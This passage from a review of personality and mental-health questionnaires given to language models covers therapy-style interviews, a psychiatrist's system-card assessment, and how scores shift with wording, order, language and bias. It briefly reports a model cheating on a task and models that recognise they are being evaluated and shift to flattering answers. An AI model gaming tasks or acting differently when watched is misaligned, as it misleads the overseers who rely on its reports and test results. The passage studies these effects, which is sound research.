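
Khadangi and colleagues treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients. They used a list of open questions meant for therapists to ask the models about early experiences, relationships, failures and the future, and then gave them more than 20 questionnaires. The chatbots described their training as a difficult childhood. Grok and Gemini kept returning to a few events, such as having their answers corrected through human feedback and undergoing safety tests in which people tried to trick them. Claude repeatedly declined the role of client and said it had no feelings to report.

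Scores depended heavily on how the questions were presented. When given one question at a time, a ChatGPT model in its extended thinking mode scored 12 of 21 on the GAD-7 and the maximum of 80 on a worry questionnaire. When given each questionnaire whole, it scored 0 and 16, the lowest possible on both. Gemini's scores often stayed high either way.

In a later version of the paper, from July 2026, Khadangi and colleagues added experiments with 525 sessions. One compared four styles of interviewing, with 25 sessions for each, and ended with the GAD-7:

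| Interviewer's style | Average GAD-7 score | Moderate or severe range |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 | 80% of sessions |
| Cognitive therapy, restating each answer | 14.0 | 96% of sessions |
| Neutral structured interview | 0.04 | None |
| Declining emotional involvement | 0.00 | None |

This is strong evidence that the scores were a reaction to the prompt. The items were the same in all four conditions, and in every session the models could name the questionnaire when asked.

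Khadangi and colleagues argue that the stories themselves are more than role play. The models mentioned the same themes when each question came in a fresh conversation, and when the setting was a performance review instead of therapy. Contradicting the story halfway through did not reliably reduce these themes. The researchers conclude that the models consistently describe themselves in terms of training, evaluation and constraint, and call this stable pattern an "alignment conflict schema". They do not claim that the models suffer.

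There is good evidence that the pattern is stable, but much of what the models describe is true. Companies do train, test and restrict chatbots, and a chatbot has little other past to talk about. The question that brought out the most themes asked how the model relates to the people who "evaluate or rely on" it, so the question itself mentioned evaluation. The emotional part of the pattern was much less stable. When the researchers told the models to describe themselves in the third person and without emotional language, shame appeared in none of the 175 answers, while 60% still mentioned training.

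A learned way of talking about symptoms explains these results better than a disorder does. Each company's training may have taught its model a somewhat different way of talking about them, since Gemini talked more about shame, Grok about being watched and judged, and ChatGPT about its limits.

### A psychiatrist's assessment in a system card

In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. The model's system card, a report on how the company tested it, includes an assessment by an outside psychiatrist. The psychiatrist talked with an early version for about 20 hours, in blocks of four to six hours, and used a psychodynamic approach, which looks for unconscious patterns and emotional conflicts.

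The psychiatrist concluded that Claude had a "relatively healthy neurotic organization". It showed good contact with reality and good impulse control, but also exaggerated worry, constant self-monitoring and a compulsion to comply. Its main concerns were being alone, having no continuity between conversations, being unsure of its identity, and having to earn its worth. The psychiatrist found no psychosis and no severe personality disturbance. The only sign of a borderline personality was a mildly unclear sense of identity.

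The psychiatrist also wrote 400 emotionally charged prompts to test for psychological defenses, such as denial or using abstract reasoning to avoid a feeling, and added 75 control prompts. Another Claude model scored the answers and found a defense in 2% of Mythos Preview's answers, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 4, an earlier model. The trend may be real, but a judge from the same model family could share the habits it is supposed to detect.

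Anthropic calls the assessments exploratory and does not treat the psychodynamic concepts as evidence that Claude's underlying processes are human. Even so, it predicts that the model will function well while carrying "internalized distress" from a fear of failure, which goes well beyond what conversations can establish. The same system card summarizes interviews by Eleos AI Research, an outside group that studies AI welfare. Eleos found that what the model said about itself closely matched the section on Claude's nature in its constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. This supports the reading that Claude has learned how to talk about itself. *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare*, a blog post on the system card of another Claude model, similarly argues that the model learned to give approved answers about itself.

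Anthropic also measured activity inside the model, which does not depend on the model's answers to questions about itself. When a software tool kept returning nothing, Mythos Preview tried 847 times to get around the problem, and an internal pattern that represents the concept "desperate" gradually became more active. In some other cases, patterns for negative emotions became more active shortly before the model cheated on a task. We would expect a symptom to be linked to behavior, so these findings are better evidence of a symptom than any questionnaire score. They are still not conclusive, because a pattern that represents desperation might also become active when a model writes about a desperate character.

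## How scores change with wording, order, conversation and language

A model's personality score can change when a researcher runs the same prompt again, or when the researcher changes something that should not matter, such as the order of the items. At temperature zero, a model gives nearly the same answers to the same prompt every time, but a small change in the prompt can still produce a different profile.

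### Running the same prompt again

Average scores on the Big Five Inventory usually vary little between runs. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports 20 runs of the test each for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5. The standard deviations across runs were between 0.11 and 0.39, compared with 0.66 to 0.90 across people on the same traits. Changing the temperature or the amount of reasoning affected the spread but hardly changed the averages.

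Other tests give less stable results. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Language Switching on Personality Traits in LLMs*, gave GPT-4o a short Eysenck questionnaire 100 times at a temperature of 1. Each scale has six yes-or-no items, so scores run from 0 to 6. In English, extraversion averaged 3.05 with a standard deviation of 2.26. Answering by coin flip would have given a standard deviation of only about 1.2. The six answers in a run therefore tended to lean the same way, so GPT-4o looked very extraverted in some runs and very introverted in others, and the average of 3 probably describes few of them.

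### Early experiments on prompts and answer options

Most early studies used a single prompt. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, took three prompts from three earlier studies and gave all of them to the same models, ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2. One prompt listed the answers as options A to E, one numbered them, and one just asked for a number from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree). The researchers then reversed the order of the options or the direction of the scale. They used the 300-item IPIP questionnaire and a temperature close to zero, so chance explains little of the variation in ChatGPT's scores:

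| Prompt | Openness | Extraversion | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options A to E | 4.48 | 4.57 | 4.27 |
| Options A to E, reversed | 4.03 | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| Numbered options | 3.32 | 3.22 | 3.20 |
| Numbered options, reversed | 3.68 | 3.72 | 3.75 |
| Number from 1 to 5 | 2.57 | 2.47 | 2.52 |
| Number from 1 to 5, reversed | 3.60 | 3.60 | 3.55 |

Gupta and colleagues made 30 statistical comparisons for each model and found significant differences in 29 for ChatGPT and in 19 to 26 for the Llama 2 models. People's scores, by contrast, stay the same when researchers reverse the options. Gupta and colleagues recommend against using these questionnaires to measure the personality of language models.

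The results are strong evidence that the format changed the answers, but weaker evidence about traits, because all three scores in the table rise and fall together, as if ChatGPT became more curious, more sociable and more anxious at once. One Llama 2 result suggests why. When options A to E were reversed, the 13-billion-parameter model scored exactly 4 on all 60 neuroticism items and nearly all the openness items. The model most likely chose the same option every time, and the researchers seem to have averaged the raw answers without flipping the reverse-keyed items. If so, the table shows how strongly each format pulled the answers towards one end of the scale, rather than trait scores in the usual sense.

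The three prompts also differed in several ways at once, including the labels, the wording and the position of the item, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of psychological tests on language models, describes a larger experiment in which Huang and colleagues systematically tested 2,500 combinations of instructions, item wordings, languages, answer labels and orders. This design allows researchers to estimate the effect of each change separately.

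### The PERSIST experiments

The largest study of this kind is PERSIST, which Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) reported in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They collected more than two million responses from 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models took the BFI and the Short Dark Triad, 71 items in total. The researchers put the items in 250 random orders and used 100 paraphrases of each item. They also varied the assigned character, the use of reasoning, and whether the model could see its earlier answers.

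Tosato and colleagues mainly measure the standard deviation of a model's answers to one item across runs. It generally fell as models got larger, but stayed above 0.3 even for models with more than 400 billion parameters. They call this substantial instability, though it is fairly small for a single item. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the other has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the answers to nine such items vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Averaging reduces the variation less if a certain order pushes many answers in the same direction.

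Larger models also gave more extreme answers, scoring higher on traits such as agreeableness and lower on neuroticism and the dark traits. Tosato and colleagues point out that these extreme answers may explain some of the larger models' consistency, since if a model nearly always answers 5, its answers can't vary much.

Several changes that might have made the answers more consistent did not reliably do so:

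| Expected remedy | Effect on variation between runs |
|---|---|
| Larger model | Less variation, but still above 0.3 in the largest models |
| Reasoning before answering | More variation in most models |
| Items rewritten for language models | No significant change |
| Earlier questions and answers kept in the conversation | More variation in 19 models under 50 billion parameters, less in four larger ones |
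| Detailed character | Less variation for a Buddhist monk, more for a character with schizophrenia |

Most surprisingly, answers varied more when models reasoned. Variation increased with the amount of reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, and it was higher with reasoning than without it in the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models. Yet the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models usually became more certain of the number they gave. Tosato and colleagues explain that a model produces different arguments in different runs, and these lead to different answers. By the time the model writes the number, its argument has almost determined it.

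The reasoning experiment used a temperature of 0.6, while most of the others used zero. A long chain of reasoning contains hundreds of tokens, each chosen partly by chance, so chance has many more opportunities to affect the answer. The result therefore describes variation between runs of the same model, and it doesn't show that reasoning makes a model more sensitive to item order or wording.

Researchers rewrote test items to check whether models answer inconsistently because the questions make no sense for them. For example, "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects." The answers varied about as much as before, so the human content of the original items can't be the whole explanation.

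In the four models above 50 billion parameters, but not in the smaller ones, paraphrasing caused more variation than reordering alone. This may not be a flaw, because two paraphrases rarely mean exactly the same thing, and larger models may be better at detecting small differences in how strongly they are worded.

The results for large models need caution for another reason. Tosato and colleagues report very low p-values for them, meaning that the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. They tested only four large models, which is too few to produce such values if each model counts as one observation, so the tests must have counted the questions separately. The results are therefore good evidence about these four models but much weaker evidence about large models in general.

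Tosato and colleagues mostly report whether an effect is statistically significant, and seldom how large it is. One exception is a correlation of −.51 between a model's size and the change in variation when it could see its earlier answers. With those answers visible, variation tended to fall more, or rise less, in larger models.

They conclude that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behavior. Their experiments don't show this, because they measured questionnaire answers and did not compare architectures. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) also found that scores changed a lot between runs and between three phrasings of the same items, but it proposes a more modest interpretation. It treats a model's personality as a distribution of possible scores instead of a fixed value. Under this interpretation, a researcher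 would report how a score varies over many prompts as well as its average for one.

### What the earlier conversation changes

In PERSIST, the models answered one item after another in a continuing conversation, and reordering the items changed their answers. Asking each item in a fresh conversation avoids order effects, but people often talk to a chatbot at length, so a score obtained this way may not describe how the model behaves late in a long conversation.

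Even a conversation about something else can change a model's answers. In *Stick to your Role!* (2024), models played fictional characters or real people, talked about various topics and then answered a questionnaire about personal values. The researchers checked whether the characters' ranking on each value stayed the same, such as whether the character who valued tradition most after one conversation still did after another. The Mixtral, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-3.5 models were more stable than the Llama 2 and Phi models, but all were less stable than people. The study measured how well models maintained assigned characters, and it used values instead of personality traits.

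In a longer conversation, a model can keep describing its character the same way while playing it differently. *Stable Personas* (2026) compares models' self-reports with observer ratings at turns 6 and 18 of a conversation. For characters with strong versions of the assigned characteristics, self-reports rose by 0.20 points on average, while observer ratings fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described the character. For moderate characters, self-reports did not change and observer ratings fell by 1.3 to 3.3 points. The models may keep repeating the description in their prompt when they fill in the questionnaire, in which case repeating the test later in the conversation would miss the change.

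These are small effects compared with the rise in anxiety scores after traumatic stories and warm interviews.

### The same test in another language

Translating a questionnaire changes every word of it, but ideally not what it measures. PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, a Hungarian news article, summarizes a 2026 study in *Royal Society Open Science* that tested five chatbots this way. Researchers in China gave the BFI-2 to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat in English and Chinese, and to Le Chat in French as well. They ran each test 30 times. The openness scores of two models moved in opposite directions:

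| Model | English | Chinese | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.74 | 4.03 | −0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.38 | 4.81 | +0.43 |

Each model answered fairly consistently between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain differences of this size. The researchers also found differences in agreeableness and conscientiousness. The models' profiles did not closely match those of people in the countries where their developers are based.

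A change in scores between languages does not by itself rule out a trait, since bilingual people's scores change too. Amidei and colleagues cite a study in which Spanish-English bilinguals scored higher on extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness in English than in Spanish, and lower on neuroticism. But a bilingual person usually draws on the same experiences and habits in both languages, while a model may have learned its English and Chinese answers from largely different texts.

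A difference in scores between languages has at least three possible explanations. First, a Chinese item may be stronger or weaker than the English original it translates. Second, people who write in Chinese may, for cultural reasons, describe themselves differently from people who write in English, and a model learns from both. Third, texts in one language may contain fewer extreme ratings, so a model may choose 4 instead of 5 in that language whatever the item is about.

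Translation alone does not easily explain the opposite results for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. If the Chinese openness items were harder to agree with, both models should have scored lower in Chinese. A general habit of avoiding extreme answers in Chinese does not explain the results either, because DeepSeek-V3's score became more extreme. The models must differ in some way, such as in the Chinese text they learned from or in how their developers trained them to answer in each language.

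Such differences can cancel out in averages over several models. In *AIPsychoBench*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested six models in eight languages on 112 scales, and expressed each difference from English as a percentage of the maximum score. On the BFI, every average difference was below 5%. By the same calculation, GPT-4o's openness fell by 14% in Chinese and DeepSeek-V3's rose by 9%, which would average out to a fall of only 3%.

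Xie and colleagues did find larger average differences on 43 of the 112 scales. The largest was on a scale that measures how much a person's self-worth depends on God's love, where scores were 20% higher in Arabic than in English. This fits the cultural explanation, since religious language is probably more common in the Arabic text that models learn from. Culture does not as easily explain why extraversion was 8% higher in Russian on an Eysenck questionnaire but less than 1% higher on the BFI. The items or the machine translation could be responsible.

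### Separating language from translation and culture

Amidei and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of translation. They gave GPT-4o the Eysenck questionnaire in English and five other languages, first in versions psychologists had adapted and checked, and then in versions from Google Translate. If the language itself matters, the scores should stay about the same when only the translation changes.

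The checked and machine-translated versions of the test mostly gave similar extraversion scores. In Brazilian Portuguese, GPT-4o scored 4.18 with the checked version and 4.17 with the machine translation, compared with 3.05 in English. But in Spanish, the machine translation raised extraversion from 3.61 to 4.60 and lowered neuroticism from 2.79 to 1.15. Amidei and colleagues conclude that differences in extraversion and neuroticism come more from the language than from the translation. Their results support this for some languages, but half of the 20 comparisons between the two versions were statistically significant, so translation matters too.

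Amidei and colleagues also kept the questionnaire in English and told GPT-4o to answer as a native speaker from a particular country. Extraversion rose from 3.05 without a country to 4.75 for the UK, 5.78 for the United States and 5.97 for Australia. Naming a country had a larger effect than translating the questionnaire into any of the five other languages. When they asked GPT-4o to explain its answers, its explanations relied on national stereotypes.

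Language and culture can have opposite effects. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o rated how depressed a person in a short story was. The researchers varied the language of the message separately from where the person lived. Ratings were higher in English (68.2) than in Chinese (66.7), but higher for a Chinese person in China (68.6) than for an American in the United States (66.3). If the researchers had compared only an American in English with a Chinese person in Chinese, the two effects would have partly canceled out.

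A study that separates all three explanations would vary language and culture independently in this way. It would also need several translations of each item, to show how much the wording matters, and equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. An increase in openness should raise agreement with "Enjoy thinking about new ideas" and lower agreement with "Dislike changes," while a tendency to agree more in one language would raise agreement with both. A tendency to avoid extreme answers would pull both towards the middle. The study would have to test several models, because the effect may differ between them. Even then, comparing the size of a trait across languages would require measurement invariance.

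### Simulating people from a country

When GPT-4o completes a questionnaire in Korean, the score shows how it answers in that language. If researchers instead ask it to answer as a Korean, the score shows how it portrays Koreans, and they can compare that score with those of real Koreans.

In *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*, Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak (2025) compared the United States and South Korea. In August 2023 they told GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to play an adult from one of the two countries and gave them the Ten-Item Personality Inventory in English or Korean, collecting 1,000 responses for each combination. In the human samples, South Koreans scored lower than Americans on all five traits when each group took the test in its own language. GPT-4 reproduced all five differences when the language matched the country.

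The other combinations show where these differences came from. Scores on this test run from 2 to 14, and GPT-4's averages on two traits were:

| Simulated person | Language of the test | Conscientiousness | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | English | 12.57 | 10.04 |
| South Korean | English | 12.43 | 8.90 |
| American | Korean | 11.71 | 10.66 |
| South Korean | Korean | 11.57 | 9.60 |

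Simulating a South Korean instead of an American lowered conscientiousness by only 0.14 points, while using the Korean version of the test lowered it by 0.86. Most of the apparent difference in conscientiousness between the two nationalities therefore came from the Korean version of the test. Nationality mattered more for extraversion. Playing a South Korean lowered the score by more than a point, while using the Korean test raised it by about 0.6 to 0.7. Simulated South Koreans scored slightly higher on agreeableness than simulated Americans when both took the Korean test.

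GPT-4 also reproduced the direction of the differences much better than the scores themselves. Its scores were on average 1.1 points too high for Americans and 1.7 points too high for South Koreans, and they varied much less than people's. The two emotional stability items correlate fairly well in people's answers but only weakly in GPT-4's.

The scores can also be too low. In *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?*, GPT-4 simulated how a sample of 829 people in Spain would answer the Eysenck questionnaire that Amidei and colleagues used. The real sample averaged 4.56 out of 6 on extraversion, but the simulated one averaged 2.21 in Spanish, which made a fairly outgoing group look introverted.

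## Flattering answers, one-sided answers and memorized tests

Even when a model answers consistently, its score may come from something other than the trait being tested. The model may choose answers that make it look good, favor one end of the scale whatever the item says, or have learned the test from its training data. There is good evidence that the first two affect scores. Models have learned a lot about personality tests, but it is much less clear whether this knowledge changes their scores.

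### Answers that look good

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. On the Big Five, most people consider low neuroticism and high scores on the other four traits desirable. Chatbots usually score roughly this way, so a survey alone can't show whether a model has these traits or just picks flattering answers. An experiment can help tell these apart if researchers keep the items the same but vary how obvious it is that they belong to a personality test.

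Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, did this by changing how many items a model saw at once. They split a 100-item IPIP questionnaire into batches of 1 to 20 items and started a new conversation for each batch. With larger batches, GPT-4's scores on all five traits moved in the desirable direction:

| Trait | One item at a time | 20 items at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
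|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

The average change was 1.20 standard deviations, which for a person would mean moving from the middle of the population to roughly the top 12%. The other models also shifted, and larger and newer ones generally shifted more. The change between giving 1 item at a time and giving 10 was 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and 0.18 for Llama 2.

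Salecha and colleagues argue that the models inferred that they were being evaluated. When shown five random items and asked where they came from, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. Recognition doesn't fully predict the size of the shift, since both Claude 3 models shifted much less than GPT-4. The more convincing evidence is that telling GPT-4 it was taking a Big Five survey changed its answers about as much as showing it five items at once, even when it saw only one item, so the length of the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

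The researchers also checked whether GPT-4 simply agreed more with everything when it saw more items. They wrote one version of the questionnaire in which agreement always counted towards the trait and another in which it always counted against it. Scores shifted by 1.15 standard deviations in the first version and 0.54 in the second, compared with 1.22 for the original mix. If GPT-4 had only been agreeing more, its scores for the four desirable traits would have fallen in the second version. They rose, so a tendency to agree can explain at most part of the effect. The smaller shift may also have come from the wording, because the reversed items contained negations, which language models handle less reliably.

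In these experiments, GPT-4's answers to single items were close to the middle of the scale on most traits. It may have given noncommittal answers when it had little context and clearer ones when it had more. If so, the single-item scores don't necessarily reflect honest answers.

Later evidence raises the same problem. O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, asked four OpenAI models to imagine being a random member of the public and fill in four health questionnaires. The models saw the items either one at a time or all together, with 100 runs for each combination of model, questionnaire and format. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the models gave significantly healthier answers when they saw all the items. The differences were large on the GAD-7 for anxiety and the PHQ-9 for depression:

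| Model | GAD-7, items alone | GAD-7, together | PHQ-9, items alone | PHQ-9, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15.8 | 7.7 | 17.5 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 7.6 | 13.5 | 7.3 |
| o1-mini | 14.1 | 8.5 | 14.6 | 8.7 |
| o1 | 13.3 | 10.1 | 13.5 | 11.2 |

Both exceptions were on a questionnaire about alcohol. GPT-4o's score barely changed, and GPT-4o mini reported more drinking when it saw all the items.

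O'Malley considers social desirability the simplest explanation but can't rule out others, such as the longer prompt leading the models to write in a more clinical style. The population averages that O'Malley lists suggest that seeing the whole questionnaire may simply have helped the models estimate how people usually answer. People score about 3 on both the GAD-7 and the PHQ-9, so the healthier answers were also more realistic for a random member of the public. On a lifestyle questionnaire with a population average of 74, the models scored 60 to 64 when they saw one item at a time and 71 to 75 when they saw all the items together. To separate these explanations, O'Malley suggests surrounding test items with neutral filler, which would vary how obvious the purpose of the questions is while keeping the prompt the same length.

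Researchers can't avoid desirable answers just by sending one item at a time. Shao and colleagues sent items this way, and most of their newer models still scored high on the desirable traits. Newer models may recognize a personality item even when it appears alone, or their later training may have made them give desirable answers by default.

### Acquiescence

Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate that acquiescence has an effect of around 10% in surveys of people. Braun tested five models on questions about legal texts, such as whether a sentence is a definition. Each question had a neutral version that offered two options, and other versions that asked whether the first option was right, whether the model agreed with it, or whether the model disagreed with it. A model that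 tends to agree should accept the first option more often when the question suggests it.

The English results showed the opposite. GPT-4o gave these answers to 3,394 questions:

| Version of the question | Accepted the first option | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral choice between two options | 2,129 | 1,265 |
| "Is it …?" | 1,249 | 2,145 |
| "Do you agree …?" | 1,417 | 1,977 |
| "Do you disagree …?" | 1,476 (answered "no") | 1,918 (answered "yes") |

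Braun concludes that the models are biased towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. The counts don't support this very well. Braun compares the number of "no" answers in every version with the number of times the model chose the second option in the neutral version. But when the model is asked whether it disagrees, "no" means accepting the first option. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times in the neutral version and answered "no" only 1,476 times when asked whether it disagreed, which is fewer than its neutral choices would predict.

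Put more simply, GPT-4o rejected the suggested option more often in every version, and the other four models did the same in English. The neutral version always listed that option first, which may have made it more attractive and contributed to the effect. Either way, the models did not show the human tendency to agree. The wording also mattered in German and Polish, but not in a consistent way. Braun used only one wording for each version, and deciding whether a sentence is a definition is different from describing oneself, so these results are only indirect evidence about personality tests.

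### Separating a trait from a pull towards one end

A model might lean towards agreement, but it might just as easily lean towards disagreement or towards option B. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) call any such tendency a directional response bias. Acquiescence is the special case in which the model tends to agree.

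They describe an answer to an item with a simple equation:

answer = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + noise

- *m* is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.
- *θ* (theta) is the respondent's level of the trait.
- *k* is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one.
- *b* is the directional bias, positive for a pull towards high numbers and negative for a pull towards low ones.

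A high level of neuroticism moves the answers to "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" in opposite directions, while a bias moves both the same way. If there are enough items for the noise to average out, the average answers before any scores are flipped are:

- forward mean = *θ* + *b*
- reverse mean = 2*m* − *θ* + *b*

Subtracting one from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait. This gives two estimates:

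- trait = *m* + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2
- bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − *m*

Suppose a neuroticism test has equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and a model's answers average 4.5 on the forward-keyed items and 4.1 on the reverse-keyed ones. Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.5 − 4.1) / 2 = 3.2, which is close to the middle of the scale. Its bias is (4.5 + 4.1) / 2 − 3 = 1.3, a strong tendency to choose high numbers. A researcher who used only the forward-keyed items would report a neuroticism score of 4.5 and describe the model as very anxious, while one who used only the reverse-keyed items would flip 4.1 to 1.9 and describe it as very calm.

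The two quantities are easy to confuse. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) corrects an earlier audit of models that stood in for survey respondents. The original audit measured acquiescence as the forward mean minus the reverse mean. In the equation above, the bias cancels out of this difference, leaving twice the distance of the trait from the midpoint. The audit also failed to flip the models' answers to reverse-keyed items, although the human answers were already flipped. After both corrections, the estimated shift towards agreement for GPT-5.4-mini fell from 1.29 to 0.21 standard deviations.

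### How much of the difference between models is bias

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item version of the IPIP-NEO to 56 models, 46 open and 10 proprietary. They asked each item in a fresh conversation at temperature zero and compared the results with those of 20,993 people.

The comparison uses the correlation between forward and reverse means across respondents. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means, and the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, both means are high for some respondents and low for others, and the correlation is positive. The results for people and models had opposite signs on every trait:

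| Trait | Correlation across people | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.73 | +.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −.74 | +.64 |
| Extraversion | −.75 | +.81 |
| Agreeableness | −.69 | +.61 |
| Neuroticism | −.82 | +.68 |

The correlation also shows how much of the variation comes from bias. Let *T* be the variance of the trait across respondents and *B* the variance of the bias. If the two are independent and noise is negligible, both means have a variance of *T* + *B*. Their covariance is *B* − *T*, because the bias moves them in the same direction and the trait moves them in opposite directions. The correlation *ρ* (rho) is therefore (*B* − *T*) / (*B* + *T*), and rearranging gives:

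bias share = *B* / (*T* + *B*) = (1 + *ρ*) / 2

For neuroticism, bias accounts for (1 + .68) / 2 = 84% of the systematic differences between models and (1 − .82) / 2 = 9% of those between people. Across the five traits, the range is 81% to 90% for models and 9% to 16% for people. Five models gave the same number for all 300 items, as a Llama 2 model seems to have done for Gupta and colleagues. Without these five, the correlations fall to between .55 and .74, but bias still explains most of the variation.

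This is strong evidence that a difference between two models' answers often doesn't reflect a difference in the trait. It is weaker evidence about what the models have in common, because a high level of agreeableness shared by all 56 models would add nothing to the variation between them. On a questionnaire with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, directional bias also cancels out of the final score, so it can't by itself explain why a chatbot scores 4.5 on conscientiousness, but social desirability bias can.

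Unbalanced questionnaires are a bigger problem. On the Short Dark Triad, agreement raises the score on 22 items and lowers it on only the five reverse-keyed ones. A half-point bias towards agreement therefore raises the overall average by about 0.3 points without any change in the traits.

### Why a biased test can look reliable

Directional bias can also make a test look more reliable than it is. When every item on a scale is forward-keyed, models biased towards high numbers give high answers to all of them, and models biased towards low numbers give low ones. The answers then rise and fall together across models, which produces a high Cronbach's alpha even if the items don't measure a shared trait.

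To test this, Meyer and colleagues added 24 questionnaires and tasks about risk-taking, which 1,507 people had also completed. The tasks included choices between lotteries. If the risky lottery is sometimes option A and sometimes option B, a respondent who likes risk will switch letters to follow it, while one who prefers the letter B will keep choosing B. These tasks can therefore separate trait from bias, as reverse-keyed items do.

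Across all 29 scales and tasks, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −.95 with the average correlation between items, so the models appeared less consistent on more balanced tests. On scales with few or no reversed items, alpha was .85 to .96, which psychologists would normally consider good or excellent. On balanced scales, consistency was near zero, and alpha fell to −.52 on one task. In people, the same correlation was only −.41, and their answers remained consistent on balanced scales.

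The pattern held across changes in how the researchers tested the models:

- They used fresh or continuing conversations, read the answers from text or from probabilities, and presented the response options in normal or reversed order. The correlation stayed between −.83 and −.95.
- It was about the same for models above and below 7.5 billion parameters.
- Negated wording does not explain it. Leaving out the negated items from the Big Five questionnaire hardly changed the correlations between forward and reverse means.

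The lottery results also matter for research on behavior, because replacing a questionnaire with a task doesn't remove the bias if the relevant choice always has the same label or position.

However, a high alpha in an earlier study may not result from bias. Serapio-García and colleagues assigned characters to the models they tested, while Meyer and colleagues treated each model as one respondent without an assigned character. A model with no clear traits of its own may still play different characters consistently.

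### Better models are less biased

Among the open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large as the median person's on openness and extraversion.

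Meyer and colleagues also compared bias across 14 scales and tasks that had both kinds of items. On their index, the proprietary models averaged 0.23, the open models 0.48 and the average person 0.09. They conclude that even leading models, including Claude Opus and GPT-5.4, remain well outside the human range. The comparison with the average person exaggerates this gap, because averaging people's answers cancels out their opposite tendencies to agree or disagree, while each model's bias counts in full. Comparing the models with the median person's bias is fairer, and on that comparison the proprietary models come close on some traits. The size of the remaining gap is uncertain because the study included only ten proprietary models.

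### Why this is different from flattery or agreement

Meyer and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that training models to please users causes directional bias. First, if models had learned to agree with people, their biases should all point towards agreement, but some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones. Second, a model giving flattering answers about its calmness would disagree with "I worry about things" and agree with "I keep my cool". These answers change direction with the item, as they would if the model really were calm, so the equation counts them as part of the trait, not as directional bias.

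The method removes directional bias, a pull towards one end of the scale, but its trait estimate still includes any social desirability bias. The remaining 10% to 19% of variation therefore may not be variation in a trait.

The biases were also fairly stable within a model, especially across parts of the same questionnaire, and less so between questionnaires and tasks. This may help explain how classifiers in the study by Shao and colleagues could identify models from their answers, since a stable preference for certain numbers is enough to make a model recognizable. Meyer and colleagues describe the profiles as artifacts of the test and not properties of the models. The claim that they are artifacts is well supported, but a stable preference for high numbers is also a property of a model, even though it isn't a personality trait.

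The researchers don't know what causes the bias. They tested only models that had gone through post-training, covered only personality and risk, and used a temperature of zero. Their equation also leaves out other habits, such as choosing extreme answers or the middle of the scale. They add that many items assume a body or a social life, so models might give more stable answers to questions that make sense for them.

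### Have models memorized the tests?

Popular questionnaires appear in many papers and websites, so models have probably seen them in training. Researchers call this data contamination. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for it in 21 models, using the BFI, the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire on values and one on moral views. They gave the models five tasks:

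- **Recall an item.** The model received the name of the questionnaire and the number of an item, and had to write out the item. A program then rated how similar its meaning was to the original. For the baseline, the researchers compared the original item with a general description of the trait it measures.
- **Fill in a keyword.** The model had to supply a missing word, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved". No model is certain never to have seen the items, so the researchers used the scores near the bottom of their sample as a rough baseline.
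- **Name the trait.** The model had to choose which trait an item measures. The baseline is random guessing.
- **Score the options.** The model had to give the number of points for each possible answer, which requires flipping the scores of reverse-keyed items. The baseline is again random guessing.
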